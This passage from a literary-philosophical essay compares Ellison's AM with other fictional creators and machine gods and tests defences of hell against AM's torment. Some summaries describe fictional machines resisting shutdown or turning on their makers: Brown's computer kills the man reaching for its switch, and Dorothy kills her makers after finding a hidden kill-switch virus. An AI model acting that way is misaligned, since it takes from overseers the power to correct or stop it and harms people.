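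These descriptions do not fit together easily. A random universe cannot hate anyone, but AM tells Ted at length how much it hates him. Randomness fits AM's choice of captives, for which Ellison pointed out that he had never given a reason. It does not fit the tortures, because AM tailored several of them to the victim, as when it made a professor into something like an ape. The comparison to an unloved child is much closer to the story because it matches the grievance Ted describes. Ellison was also talking about two works at once, and when he called AM's behaviour random he meant AM "in this game".

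"AM is God" also cannot mean that AM is the God believers worship, since Ellison thought no such God existed. He probably meant that a God who ran this world would have to resemble AM, which is similar to Twain's remark. If so, he was using AM to illustrate the world's cruelty. Earlier, in the revised text of 1979, he had Ted say that AM "wasn't God, he was a machine". Ted's opinions are not necessarily Ellison's, but Ellison chose to add this one twelve years after the first printing.

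### Ted's last act

Ellison was more consistent about the killings. According to Harris-Fain, he claimed in "Memoir", his 1981 essay about writing the story, that Ted's actions are godlike because Ted overcomes his paranoia out of love and kills the others to end their suffering, even though this leaves him alone for eternity. *The Essential Ellison* reported in 1987 that he had intended "a positive, humanistic, upbeat story". In 2013 he told Toperzer that Ted and Ellen had performed "an act of great mercy", and that it showed a spark of humanity which will "do the unspeakable in the name of kindness".

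In the same interview, however, Ellison called Ted psychotic. He said that anything Ted says may be true or may be a delusion, and that readers have nobody else to rely on. This is almost exactly Henningfeld's argument, and it weakens the case that Ted acted out of mercy. Ellison could still believe in Ted's mercy because he knew what he had meant to happen in the ice cavern. He therefore answers Slusser's question about whether Ted acted from love or disguised hate, but only by explaining what he intended, and a reader who has just the story is as uncertain as before.

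Ellison's "godlike" also differs from Ower's "Christ-like". If "we are God", then Ted is godlike because he is human at his best, and he does not need to resemble Christ. Harris-Fain's reading of Ted as a human hero is very close to this, but it is not independent confirmation, because Harris-Fain had Ellison's "Memoir" to draw on and had asked Ellison about the text.

### Gods that live by belief

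Ellison returned to gods in "The Deathbird" (1973), which retells Genesis with a mad God and the serpent as humanity's ally. Harris-Fain describes its God as childish and insane, and compares him with AM, which treats people as toys and throws a tantrum when four of them die.

Two years later the story appeared in *Deathbird Stories*, a collection whose premise is that a god lives only as long as people believe in it. This reverses the usual relation between creator and creature, because the worshippers keep the god in existence.

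Ellison's account of gods in *Deathbird Stories* only partly fits AM. Human beings made AM, as they made those gods, but AM does not need anyone's belief. Ted decides at one point that AM is God and later that it is not, and AM is equally powerful both times. Nobody in the caverns worships it, and when Ted prays, he prays to Jesus. AM only resembles a god, whereas the gods in the collection are gods because of what they do for believers, and they depend on doing it.

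"The Deathbird" is more useful for dating Ellison's ideas. Ellison added the line in which Ted thinks of AM as "God as Daddy the Deranged" in 1979, six years after writing about a deranged God in "The Deathbird." He may have been spelling out what he had always meant, or adding a newer idea to an old story. Either way, a critic who uses the line as evidence of what Ellison thought in 1967 is relying on something he wrote in the 1970s.

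### Two stories from *Dangerous Visions*

In 1967, the year AM first appeared in print, Ellison also published *Dangerous Visions*, an anthology for which he had requested new stories from other writers. At least two of those stories were about gods.

In Damon Knight's "Shall the Dust Praise Thee?", God comes to Earth for the Day of Wrath and finds nobody to judge. His angels explain that a war between England, Russia, China and America has killed everything, leaving only dust and stone. The last people left him a message: "WE WERE HERE. WHERE WERE YOU?" Knight took the title from Psalm 30, where the speaker begs God to spare him, arguing that dust cannot praise him. Knight's agent refused to handle the story and suggested that an atheist journal in Moscow might buy it.

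Knight's and Ellison's stories start with nearly the same war but lead to opposite situations. Knight's God has wrath but no one to punish, while AM spares five people so that it will have someone to punish. The message in Knight's story is also a complaint that God was absent, which nobody could say of AM. The complaint makes sense only if people had expected God to look after them, so it belongs to the problem of evil in its ordinary form. The closest parallel in Ellison's story is Ted's unanswered prayer.

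According to a blog review, *"Judas" (1967)* (2019), human beings in John Brunner's "Judas" build robots superior to themselves in every way, the robots declare themselves gods, and the humans worship them. The story is about a confrontation between a human and a robot god. The reviewer at first took the religion for Christianity, until details such as a wheel in place of the cross showed otherwise. Like AM, Brunner's robots are human products that outgrew their makers, but they have worshippers and AM has none, so they would qualify as gods under the premise of *Deathbird Stories* and AM would not.

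The reviewer also notices how many of the anthology's writers used religion to make their stories dangerous. AM's burning bush may therefore reflect what science fiction writers found daring in 1967 as well as Ellison's childhood. The anthology is imperfect evidence for this, because Ellison chose its contents. One of the hosts of Chrononauts thinks he pushed his contributors towards darkness and nastiness, and says that Philip K. Dick had misgivings about his own story for that reason. The similarities also don't show that any of these three writers borrowed from another. "I Have No Mouth" was in print by March, before the anthology came out.

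### Ellison against his critics

Most of Ellison's datable statements about AM are later than the first critical readings.

| Year | Ellison | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Publishes the story and *Dangerous Visions* | |
| 1973 | Publishes "The Deathbird" | |
| 1974 | | Ower: AM is God inverted |
| 1975 | Publishes *Deathbird Stories* | |
| 1976 | | Brady: AM is an idol |
| 1977 | | Slusser: AM is not a god |
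| 1979 | Adds Ted's lines about God to the text | |
| 1981 | "Memoir": Ted's act is godlike | |
| 1991 | | Harris-Fain: Ted is the godlike one |
| 2008 | Calls a priest's reading "all wrong" | |
| 2013 | "AM is God"; the killings were merciful | |

Some of the remarks that Harris-Fain quotes without a date could be older than Ower's essay. In the rest, Ellison may have been reacting to critics as well as remembering.

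Ellison and Ower agree that AM reflects the people who made it, but they explain the disaster differently. Ower thinks humanity takes God's status for itself by creating a mind equal to its own, and he recalls old legends about what happens to "a finite, fallen creature" who does so. Ellison didn't believe in a Fall, or in a God whose rights anyone could violate. He thought AM went wrong as many inventions do, because people built it to kill and put their own failings into it.

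The conflict is sharper with Brady, who thought Ellison was attacking only a false picture of God. Ellison was an atheist who thought every picture of God was false, which is strong evidence against Brady's claim if it is about what Ellison meant. A religious reader can still find the false God Brady describes in the story.

Ellison's attempt to correct a critic was less impressive than he made it sound. He told The A.V. Club that he once attended a Modern Language Association session where a Jesuit priest explained the story as, among other things, a conflict between God and man. Invited to respond, Ellison said the priest had based a theory about a "bitch-goddess" on Ellen without noticing that she is black, and he read a line aloud from the priest's copy to prove it. The objection was good, but anyone with the book could have made it, and it did not address the claim about God and man.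 Five years after telling this anecdote, Ellison said that AM is God.

Ellison's memory was not perfect either. He quoted the line about Ellen's face differently in 2008 and 2013. He often said he had written the story in a single night, but in his original introduction to it he said it took a year and a half. Such slips matter more for his account of what he had in mind on a particular night in the 1960s than for his reports of lasting convictions, such as his atheism.

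An author's statements are most useful when they supply facts that nobody else could. Ellison said in 2008 that the mouthless sufferer of the title came from a drawing by his friend William Rotsler of a creature like a rag doll, with stitches for a mouth and the future title as its caption. Without that statement, a critic might have traced the figure to Isaiah's suffering servant, who "opened not his mouth". A claim about a source needs this kind of evidence, and Ellison offered nothing comparable for AM's divinity. When Toperzer asked how he envisioned God, he talked about football, the lottery and cancer, and did not mention Exodus. The case for Exodus as a source therefore still rests on the name and the burning bush. Where Ellison's later account disagrees with the story, the story is better evidence. For example, he likens AM to a universe that does not care, but in the story AM cares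 enough to hate.

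## Other stories of makers, creatures and machine gods

Adam in John Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667) and the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) both voice a version of AM's grievance against its builders. Later writers imagined machines that become gods without any such grievance. Comparing the two kinds of story helps to separate AM's anger from its power.

### Adam and Frankenstein's creature

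In Book 10 of *Paradise Lost*, Adam has eaten the forbidden fruit and God has sentenced him to hard labour and death. "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" he asks. He did not choose to exist, so he thinks it would be fair for God to turn him back into dust. He thinks losing Eden is penalty enough and cannot see why God has added "the sense of endless woes".

Adam then argues against himself. He enjoyed the garden, so it is too late to object to its terms. If a son of his disobeyed him and said that he had never asked to be born, Adam would not accept the excuse. Adam thinks God has a stronger claim to his service than a father has to a son's, because God chose to make him, whereas a father has children by natural necessity. He decides that the sentence is fair. God has already defended himself in Book 3 by saying that he made humanity "sufficient to have stood, though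 free to fall".

Shelley put the opening lines of Adam's speech on the title page of *Frankenstein*. Victor Frankenstein brings a body to life, is horrified by its appearance and runs away. The creature teaches himself to read, finds a copy of *Paradise Lost* and takes it for a true history. When he next meets Victor, he says that he ought to have been Victor's Adam but is more like the fallen angel, and that "misery made me a fiend". He asks for a female companion and promises to go away with her and leave people in peace. Victor agrees, then destroys the companion before finishing her.

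The epigraph and the creature's reading are the kind of evidence that a claim of descent needs, because they show that Shelley took the complaint from Milton. She also made it harder to answer. Adam had a garden, a companion and clear instructions, while the creature had nothing from Victor except life. His case can be set out as an argument:

1. Anyone who makes a being that can suffer is responsible for the needs it has because of how they made it.
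2. Victor could have tried to meet the creature's needs, or could have made no creature at all.
3. He made the creature and then abandoned him.
4. Therefore Victor wronged the creature.

The argument leaves out the fact that the creature never asked to exist. No maker can ask a being's permission before it exists, so if making someone without permission were wrong, every parent would be guilty of it. Still, the lack of permission matters because it means Victor cannot reply that the creature accepted a hard life in exchange for something, as Adam says of himself. Adam's point about choice also counts against Victor. If Victor was free not to make anyone, he has more to answer for than a parent who had a child by natural necessity.

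Victor accepts most of this. As he is dying, he says he was bound to make the creature as happy as he could, but his duty to his own species came first. He had feared that the companion would have children and that their descendants would threaten humanity. That fear is a serious reason for refusing to make the companion, but it doesn't excuse his running away on the first night, when the creature had harmed nobody.

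AM has the same complaint as Victor's creature but a weaker case against the people it blames. Victor chose to create his creature, whereas AM's builders made it conscious only by accident. They were at most careless, and AM killed them before they had much chance to put things right.

### When the creature has the power

A creature wronged by its maker does not necessarily have the right to torture the maker. It might be entitled to receive help, or to disobey, but not to take revenge. Adam never has to consider the difference because he cannot hurt God.

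Shelley's creature can hurt Victor. He has already killed Victor's young brother when he tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master," and he goes on to kill Victor's friend and his bride. Victor chases him towards the North Pole, and the creature leaves food and messages to keep him going. One message reads "you live, and my power is complete". Victor says that he carries an "eternal hell" about with him. The maker is now the damned one, and his creature keeps him alive to suffer in the ice, as AM does with Ted. This likeness does not show that Ellison had *Frankenstein* in mind.

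The chase ends because the creature's power has limits. Victor dies of exhaustion, and the creature, who cannot bring him back, weeps over the body and says he will burn himself to death. AM, by contrast, can stop its last prisoner from dying. Adam worries about this kind of punishment after accepting that he must die, and wonders whether God could make a "deathless death". He reasons that God could not punish a mortal for ever because death would end the punishment, but this reasoning fails for AM's prisoner.

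The purpose of the complaint also depends on the speaker's power. Adam pleads, while the creature bargains, since Victor could still give him a companion. By the time AM speaks to Ted, it has killed everyone who might have helped it, so its grievance can explain the torture but can no longer lead to a remedy. Much like AM, the creature also takes revenge on people who had no part in making him, such as Victor's brother and bride.

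If the creature's argument is sound, it also counts against AM. AM put Ted in the same condition it resents in itself, and Ted did not ask for this either. AM did it on purpose, so it has behaved worse than its builders by the standard of its own complaint.

### Simulated persons in "Non Serviam"

In the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's story "Non Serviam", first published in 1971, the complaint comes from creatures who have no power. The title is Latin for "I will not serve", a refusal that Christian tradition attributes to Satan. The story is written as a review of an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb, who works in "personetics", the science of making persons inside a computer.

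Dobb's "personoids" have language, emotions and individual characters but no bodies. Their world has dimensions but no space, because it consists entirely of mathematics. The programmer chooses the initial mathematics, and the personoids' own activity determines much of the rest, so they have about as much freedom as people have under the laws of physics. A solitary personoid never gets beyond rudimentary thought because it has nobody to talk to, and groups of four to seven develop best.

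Dobb has almost unlimited control over them. In a passage quoted in *Personetics* (2005), a blog post about the story, he says he can change the size of their world, speed up or slow down its time, and "liquidate them, divide them, multiply them". AM uses some of the same powers on Ted.

According to the reviewer in Lem's story, an engineer who designed a mind on purely rational lines would not make it conscious. To imitate a human mind, a programmer has to put contradictions into it on purpose. The personoids' feelings must conflict with their reason, and they must be somewhat self-destructive. They experience this conflict sometimes as a glorious inner infinity and sometimes as an unbearable division. Dobb can't defend himself as Milton's God could, by claiming that he made his creatures sound and that the fault is their own, because he built the conflict into them.

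The reviewer thinks the worst cruelty of personetics comes when the personoids begin to ask where they came from and whether a conscious creator made them. Dobb knows the answer, but he watches them struggle with the question and does not tell them. Journalists have also called the personoids' spaceless world a prison, which the reviewer dismisses as nonsense.

Generations of personoids work out theologies, and Dobb records a debate about whether they owe their maker love. One side argues that they do, out of gratitude for the gift of existence. ADAN, the most radical doubter, replies that a god who wanted love and could remove all doubt about his existence would have done so. A perfectly just god could not punish anyone for not believing when he had withheld the evidence. If God could not provide the evidence, he is not almighty. Such a god might deserve pity, and even love, but none of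 the personoids' theologies allows for him. ADAN also thinks that anyone who does good is good, whether or not God exists, and that serving God adds nothing to that goodness. He concludes that the personoids should serve themselves.

ADAN's argument also replies to Pascal's wager, or at least to the version that includes hell. The wager assumes that God rewards people for betting on him, and ADAN thinks a just god would not run the world that way.

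Dobb considers answering them by attaching extra units to the computer as an afterlife, moving the personoids' "souls" into them, rewarding those who had believed in him, and annihilating or torturing the others. He does not dare even to think of eternal punishment, because he is not that much of a monster. He rejects the milder version too, as petty revenge on innocent people who had reasoned correctly. He also refuses to tell them that he exists, because he would be ashamed to hear what they would say. He can only put off the day when the university will no longer pay for the electricity and he has to switch their world off.

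*Personetics* takes the moral to be that the created owe their creator nothing, and finds Lem more ambivalent about what a creator owes the created. That seems right. ADAN refutes the maker's claim to gratitude, but Shelley's creature also wanted to establish that his maker owed him something. Dobb feels some obligation, since he keeps the machine running, but he takes no credit for doing so and calls it dirty work.

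Dobb's position is almost the reverse of AM's, since he is a human maker with a god's power over machine-made persons. He considers the doctrine of hell as the one who would have to run it, and he sees it as villainy. This is a stronger criticism of hell than any Ted makes, because Ted has only AM to judge by, and a defender of the doctrine can always say that AM is wicked and God is not. Dobb is fairly decent, and he finds that decency rules out the punishment. A traditional believer could answer that Dobb is only a professor, that he has no right to be worshipped, and that his personoids have not sinned against anyone. The last reply is the most damaging, because ADAN defends honest doubt but does not discuss the punishment of murderers.

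Lem's own view was close to the one behind Dobb's shame. In *Lem*, Rothfork quotes an interview in which Lem called himself an atheist "for moral reasons". He thought one would recognise a creator by his creation, and the world seemed to him too painful for anyone to have made deliberately.

In 1981 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reprinted "Non Serviam" in their anthology *The Mind's I*. The book ends with "Fiction", a short piece by the philosopher Robert Nozick whose narrator says that he and his readers are characters in a novel. According to book excerptise's notes on *The Mind's I*, Nozick uses the idea to ask whether an author who writes monstrous suffering can be good. If we are characters, our pain is completely real to us, even though an author might seem to harm nobody by writing Hamlet's pain, which exists only in the book. The personoids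 are in the same situation. A programmer might dismiss their distress as a pattern in a machine, but Dobb never does.

### Machine gods without a grievance

Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) is about a page long. Engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets into a single machine, and one of them asks it the first question, whether there is a God. It replies, "Yes, *now* there is a God." The man who made the final connection jumps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning from a clear sky kills him and fuses the switch shut. The joke became so familiar that in 1986 the reviewer Dave Langford complained that Raymond Leonard's novel *Omega* took endless pages to reach it.

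Brown's machine has a god's weapon and, unlike AM, announces that it is God. But it does not hate anyone. It kills one man, instantly, because he is about to turn it off. Brown doesn't say what the machine will do next, so a reader who expects it to torment people has to supply the reason.

In Poul Anderson's "Goat Song" (1972), a computer named SUM governs humanity. It claims to record every person's soul and promises to resurrect everyone someday, but so far it has used this power only to keep its human representative, the Dark Queen, young. The story retells the Greek myth of Orpheus, who went to the underworld to fetch his dead wife. A harper whose lover has died persuades the Dark Queen to take him to SUM's underground fortress. SUM agrees to restore the woman if he teaches people to worship it and walks all the way out without looking back to see whether she is following. He looks back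 at the last moment and loses her. SUM then admits that it is more interested in him as an opponent than as a servant, because it does not yet fully understand the human mind.

The harper nearly goes mad with grief. When he recovers, he uses his songs to spread the idea that people should govern themselves and destroy SUM. The story ends with him on his way to meet some of his wilder followers, who resemble the women who tore Orpheus to pieces.

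In the story, SUM does for people what a god does for believers. It offers them life after death and wants their worship in return, so it meets the test of function that AM fails. SUM doesn't need a hell, because its hold on people comes from hope. It can hurt the harper so badly only because he believes it can bring back the woman he lost. SUM's cruelty is real, but it is partly an experiment, and SUM lets him go.

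A comparison of these two machines with AM suggests that godlike power alone does not lead to endless torment, at least in fiction. Ellison also needed a motive, and the creature's grievance supplied one. Two stories are too few to establish a general rule, and Dorothy, a computer in a 1999 video game, has both a grievance and a programme for improving humanity.

### Dorothy and AM as gods

Tijana Rupčić (2024), in *Deus Ex Machina*, compares Dorothy, the villain of the horror game *Galerians*, with AM in the 1995 computer game based on Ellison's story. She uses what scholars of religion call a game-immanent approach, studying the games' plot, characters and imagery rather than the people who play them. She also suggests that players may rethink their ideas of the sacred and bring virtual spaces into their religious practice, but her method cannot test claims about players.

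Two computer scientists, Steiner and Pascalle, designed Dorothy to benefit humanity. As she grew, she began to ask why she should serve beings inferior to her. They told her that God made human beings, who must accept his authority, and that she must likewise obey the people who made her. Dorothy concluded that she could have the same authority by making people of her own. She created the Galerians, a race with powers such as telepathy and telekinesis, who were to treat her as their god. Steiner and Pascalle had hidden a virus that could destroy Dorothy. It was in the mind of Pascalle's daughter, Lilia. When Dorothy discovered this, she killed her makers and their families. The player controls Steiner's son, Rion.

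Rupčić likens Dorothy to the God of the Old Testament because both are prone to anger, jealousy and vengeance. She cites the destruction of Sodom and Gomorrah, the plagues of Egypt and the commands to annihilate enemy peoples. This is the weaker part of her comparison, since plenty of tyrants share these traits, and she grants that the God of these passages is also upholding a moral order. Dorothy upholds only her own superiority. The plot offers better evidence, because Dorothy learns about God from the Bible and sets out to surpass him, so her idea of divinity explicitly comes from scripture within the game.

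Rupčić prefers to compare AM to Uranus, the Greek sky god. Uranus hated his children and imprisoned the Titans, much as AM hates and imprisons the last five human beings. In Hesiod's poem *Theogony*, Uranus hides his children inside the earth, which also fits AM's caverns. But Uranus was the father of his prisoners, whereas people made AM. Zeus would fit better, since he belonged to a younger generation and locked the Titans, including his father, under the earth.

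Rupčić also says that AM tried to create new human beings so that it could be their god, but failed because Ellen, its only female captive, seems unable to have children. Ellen's childlessness does not show that AM wanted her to have children, and Rupčić gives no other evidence that it tried. Rupčić is more persuasive when she suggests that AM remakes the captives in its own image by giving them its despair. Ower read Ted's punishment in much the same way.

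She is inconsistent about whether AM thinks it is a god. She introduces both machines as characters who come to believe they are gods, later says that AM does not explicitly regard itself as a deity, and concludes that AM sees itself as a god because of its hatred. The second statement fits Ellison's story best, since AM only uses the imagery of a god, whereas Dorothy openly uses the title.

Rupčić returns to the creature's complaint to explain AM's motive. She writes that AM punishes humanity for an awareness "he never asked for", and thinks its lack of a body makes this worse, because AM envies the ordinary physical pleasures of the people it controls. Dorothy also has no body, but she takes this as proof that she is above human weakness.

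### Redemption in the 1995 game

Ellison designed the game with David Sears and the producer David Mullich, and he voiced AM. Early on, Sears asked him why AM had saved these five people, which the story leaves unexplained. The game gives each captive a past and a fatal flaw, and AM sends them one by one into adventures it has built around those flaws.

Benny is now a military officer who killed his own men for disappointing him, Ted is a con artist who lived off rich women, and Gorrister blames himself for having his wife committed to an institution. Nimdok is a Nazi doctor who betrayed his Jewish parents and helped to develop the techniques that AM uses to keep the captives alive. AM intends these adventures as torture, but the captives can use them to act better than they did in the past. Benny dies in place of a child whom his village has chosen as a sacrifice to AM. Nimdok helps the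 prisoners of a concentration camp to escape and gives them control of a golem, a giant of Jewish legend. They use it to kill him for his crimes.

A "spiritual barometer" on the screen rises when a character does good and falls when the character does evil, and a higher reading improves the player's chances against AM at the end. The designers set this scale, not AM, so goodness has power in AM's world whether AM likes it or not. The story has no equivalent. Only Ted keeps track of good and evil there, and his one good deed frees four people but brings him the worst punishment of all.

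The designers added guilt, which makes the captives more like the damned, who are supposed to deserve their punishment. They also made the punishment less like hell, since a wrongdoer can reform and get out. It looks more like purgatory, the state in which, according to Catholic teaching, souls on their way to heaven are purified, except that AM has no wish to purify anyone. The scheme works badly for Ellen, whose supposed flaw is her terror of enclosed spaces and the colour yellow. She has these fears because a man in yellow raped her in a lift. She has to overcome them but has nothing to atone for, yet the game places her beside a war criminal.

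When all five have succeeded, the player sends one of them into AM's mind with help from the Russian and Chinese computers that AM had absorbed. The game has seven endings. In the best one, all three computers are destroyed and 750 people frozen on the Moon wake to start again on a habitable Earth. The winning captive stays behind as a digital being, guarding the dead machines in case they wake. In five of the other endings, the captive sent into AM's mind becomes the jelly creature from the end of the story.

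Ellison had wanted a game that nobody could win. Sears said he had talked Ellison out of having only bad endings, but in 2013 Ellison still insisted that players could come close to beating AM by playing nobly but could never do it. The best ending is a compromise between their positions. Humanity survives, but the hero remains in AM's circuits as a guardian, with something to do there, unlike Ted.

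### The works compared

The table includes only the parts of each plot that bear on torment. "Supposed guilt" means what the tormentor or judge holds against the victim.

| Work | Who made whom | Motive for torment | Supposed guilt | Duration | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paradise Lost* | God made Adam | Justice, according to God | Eating the forbidden fruit | Adam's life; he fears it may be endless | Redemption through God's Son |
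| *Frankenstein* | Victor made the creature | Revenge | Abandoning the creature and destroying his companion | Until Victor dies | Death |
| "I Have No Mouth" (story) | People made AM | Hatred and revenge | Belonging to the species that made AM | 109 years for four captives; endless for Ted | Death, for four of the five |
| "I Have No Mouth" (game) | People made AM | Hatred | Past wrongs, except in Ellen's case | 109 years; endless for a captive who fails | Overcoming a flaw, then shutting AM down |
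| *Galerians* | Two scientists made Dorothy, who made the Galerians | Revenge on her makers; a plan to replace humanity | Being inferior; hiding the virus | No fixed term | The virus in Lilia's mind |
| "Non Serviam" | Dobb made the personoids | None; Dobb rejects punishing them | Not believing in their maker | None; Dobb will not consider eternal punishment | None from their world, which ends when the power does |
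| "Answer" | People made the machine | None; it kills to protect itself | Reaching for the switch | An instant | None |
| "Goat Song" | People made SUM | Control and curiosity | Looking back | Months of near-madness | Turning people against SUM |

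## Whether any defence of hell fits a machine tormentor

Defenders of hell say that the damned deserve it, chose it, or can be improved by it, and some annihilationists think that God ends the existence of the damned out of mercy. AM gives none of these reasons for what it does, but applying each reason to AM can show how much that reason depends on the punisher being God.

### Deserved punishment

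Most traditional defenders of eternal punishment have said that the damned deserve it. Their critics reply with the proportionality objection:

1. A just punishment is in proportion to the wrong.
2. A finite human being can do only a finite amount of wrong.
3. Endless suffering is an infinite punishment.
4. Therefore endless suffering is never a just punishment for a human being.

Anselm, an eleventh-century archbishop of Canterbury, would have rejected the second step. In an example of his that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, God forbids you to look in a certain direction, although it seems to you that looking would save the whole of creation from destruction. Anselm thought that if you looked, you would sin so gravely that you could never make up for it, because God is infinitely great and you disobeyed him. Ragland, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a fuller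 version of the argument, which comes down to this:

1. Other things being equal, a crime is more serious the higher the status of its victim.
2. God's status is infinitely high.
3. Every sin is a crime against God.
4. A more serious crime deserves a more serious punishment.
5. Therefore every sin deserves an infinitely serious punishment.

The first premise has some support, since killing a person is worse than killing a neighbour's dog. But killing a saint's best friend seems no worse than killing a criminal's best friend, and a sin against another person likewise wrongs God only indirectly. The third premise seems odd at first, because a thief may never have thought about God. Defenders answer that harming a baby also wrongs its mother, and that everyone is precious to God and depends on him to go on existing.

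Critics who accept retribution still deny that every sin deserves the permanent loss of happiness. They think guilt depends on what offenders knew and intended as well as on whom they offended. Even Augustinians say that Adam's sin was especially bad because he had special advantages, which implies that other people's sins are less bad. If every sin did deserve the permanent loss of happiness, it is hard to see how worse sins could deserve more. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a king who executes jaywalkers as well as murderers, whom nobody would consider just even if he used a gentler method on the jaywalkers.

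AM could not use Anselm's reply, even if the reply worked, because AM is finite. It is powerful, but its circuitry has a measurable length, and four of its prisoners got away. If AM is a more perfect kind of being than a human, a crime against it might be worse than the same crime against a human, but only finitely worse. AM meets part of the third premise, because its captives depend on it to stay alive. However, they came to depend on it only after the supposed crime, and when people built AM, it depended on them.

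### The 109-year example

When the story opens, AM has tortured five people for 109 years, a total of 545 person-years. Whether that is too much depends on what AM is punishing them for. The only offence the text suggests is that human beings made AM conscious and gave it nothing to do with its thoughts.

Suppose, very generously to AM, that humanity deserves a billion person-years of torture for this, and that three billion people share the blame equally. Each person's share would be four months. Each captive has already been tortured for 327 times that long.

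AM might reply that it killed everyone else, so the five survivors must serve the whole sentence. That would be unfair, and each captive would have to serve 200 million years. The 545 person-years served so far would be less than a millionth of the total. But the sentence would still end, and AM would then have no further reason to hold them.

A larger charge only postpones the date when the deserved punishment ends. If *n* people together deserve *C* person-years of punishment and serve it at the same time, they finish after *C*/*n* years, which is finite if *C* is. Any punishment after that is undeserved, so the deserved share of the time served shrinks towards zero as the term goes on.

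An endless punishment could be proportionate in one mathematical case, if it faded fast enough for the total pain to be finite. If the pain halved every year, for example, the total would be 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds 2. Neither the traditional doctrine nor AM's practice includes such fading. Augustine suggested that unbaptised infants would suffer the mildest condemnation, but even mild pain adds up to an infinite amount if it never lessens. AM also slows Ted's sense of time, so each calendar year may contain more suffering for him than it otherwise would.

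### Guilt by species and by further offence

The calculation assumed that the captives share their builders' guilt. Augustine made a similar assumption about everyone born after Adam, and concluded that God could justly condemn people who died in infancy. The philosopher Philip Quinn thinks this comes from treating humanity as one large person who sinned once. AM makes the same mistake in hating "humans". It would presumably have considered a child born in the caverns guilty from birth. Most retributivists reject inherited guilt in God's case too, and many would say that inheriting a defect makes a person less to blame for it.

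AM killed billions of people and tortured five, so even if every human being were equally guilty, it did not punish them equally. The American philosopher David Lewis considered a milder case in a letter that Stephanie R. Lewis published in *A Companion to David Lewis* (2015). The Roman army sometimes punished a mutinous regiment by executing one man in ten, chosen by lot. Lewis took each soldier's punishment to be a one-in-ten chance of death, but he still thought it unjust, because giving equally guilty people equal risks is not the right way to punish them equally. As far as anyone in the story knows, AM did not even choose the five by lot.

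Another way to answer the proportionality objection is to give up the claim that earthly sins deserve hell. According to the "continuing-sin response", which Himma (2003) examines in *Eternally incorrigible*, the damned keep sinning in hell and so keep earning punishment. This avoids the arithmetic above because *C* keeps growing, but it requires that the damned can still sin and never stop.

AM could say something similar about Ted, who certainly hates it and who killed three people it wanted to keep. But by the end of the story Ted can do almost nothing except think, and if his offence is hating AM, AM causes that offence by torturing him. A punishment that causes new offences could be justified for ever by those offences, whatever the prisoner had originally done. Defenders of hell face the same difficulty if they think that the misery of hell makes people hate God. They can avoid it by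 saying that the damned bring their hatred with them, but AM cannot say this of people it has tormented for a century.

The eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards gave a traditional account of hell that comes very close to AM in tone. He wrote that God shows himself in hell "only in hatred and wrath, and hatred without love", and that God never loved the damned. Edwards still thought the damned deserved their punishment. Without that claim, his account would describe only a powerful being who, like AM, hates people and hurts them.

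### Chosen separation

Many recent philosophers prefer to say that God does not impose hell on anyone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. God wants people to love him freely.
2. Not even God can make a free choice for someone else.
3. Some people may freely reject God for ever.
4. A God who respects their freedom will let them.
5. Therefore some people may stay in hell without God having wronged them.

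C. S. Lewis said that "the doors of hell are locked on the inside". Jerry Walls and R. Zachary Manis give different explanations of why nobody unlocks them. Walls thinks that people can decisively choose evil and cling to the delusions behind that choice. Manis finds in Kierkegaard the idea that the damned stay in torment out of spite, to prove that they are right and God is wrong. Andrei Buckareff and Allen Plug think the door must always be open, because a loving God would never stop offering a way out.

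According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Talbott objects to all of this with a dilemma. Someone who fully understood life with and without God, and still chose eternal misery, would be too irrational to choose freely. Someone who did not fully understand would be rejecting a caricature of God, and God could keep correcting the mistake. Walls grants that nobody with full awareness could choose evil, but says that God cannot forcibly remove delusions that people have chosen.

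John Kronen and Eric Reitan extend the idea of the open door, arguing that everyone would eventually leave given endless time. If a sinner has an even chance of repenting at each opportunity, the probability of refusing ten times is 1 in 1,024, and it approaches zero as the opportunities continue. The argument depends on the chances of repenting not shrinking too fast. If they were 1 in 4, then 1 in 9, then 1 in 16, and so on through the square numbers, the probability of never repenting would be one half. Someone who thinks bad character hardens with practice can therefore answer Kronen and Reitan, but must then explain why God lets it harden.

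AM's captives did not choose to be there. None had rejected AM before it captured them, and it blinded Benny when he tried to climb out. They cannot leave by repenting, because AM has not asked them to repent of anything. It also prevents them from killing themselves, which denies them an exit that some defenders of free choice think God would allow. Ragland says that if the damned hated God so much that they would rather not exist than depend on him, a God who respected their freedom would seem obliged to grant their wish unless he had a good reason to refuse. The captives escape only by killing each other before AM can stop them.

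The idea of a chosen hell fits AM better as a prisoner than as a jailer. Manis's account of people who remain in torment because they will not give up their malice describes AM quite well, since AM could stop torturing people at any time, and Ted doubts that torturing them reduces its hatred. But the account fits only AM's revenge, because AM did not choose the machinery it cannot leave.

### Suffering as moral improvement

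The philosopher John Hick gave the name "soul-making" to the idea that suffering helps people to become better than they could in a comfortable world. As a defence of hell it would need these premises:

1. Some virtues, such as courage and compassion, can develop only through suffering.
2. These virtues are worth the suffering that it takes to develop them.
3. The punisher inflicts suffering for the sake of these virtues, and no more than they require.
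4. The sufferer will have a chance to use them.

The fourth premise rules out the traditional hell, where the damned will never have anything else to do, but the defence works better for a temporary hell. Ragland points out that if God keeps the damned alive in the hope that they will repent, hell becomes a long course of therapy, much like purgatory except that nobody can be sure it will work. George MacDonald, a Victorian writer who rejected retribution, thought a loving parent would punish only in this way. In his view suffering "weighs nothing at all against sin", and a parent holds a child's feet to the fire only when the child needs it.

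AM's captives have had 109 years to learn something, such as patience or how to comfort one another. But their torment is hard to defend as a way of teaching them, because AM keeps damaging the abilities they would need to learn, as when it made Gorrister indifferent to everything.

Even if the killings were a success for soul-making, they would not justify AM, because AM never meant to make Ted compassionate. Ted spends much of the story despising the others, but at the end, by his own account, he gives up his only company to save them from further pain. Perhaps he could not have shown that much compassion in a comfortable life. But AM was furious when he did, and made sure that he could never act on it again.

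The 1995 computer game fits soul-making better, because the captives can overcome their past faults and a few endings reward them for it. But they improve against AM's wishes, and the second and fourth premises are true only because the designers wrote the plot that way.

### Annihilation as mercy

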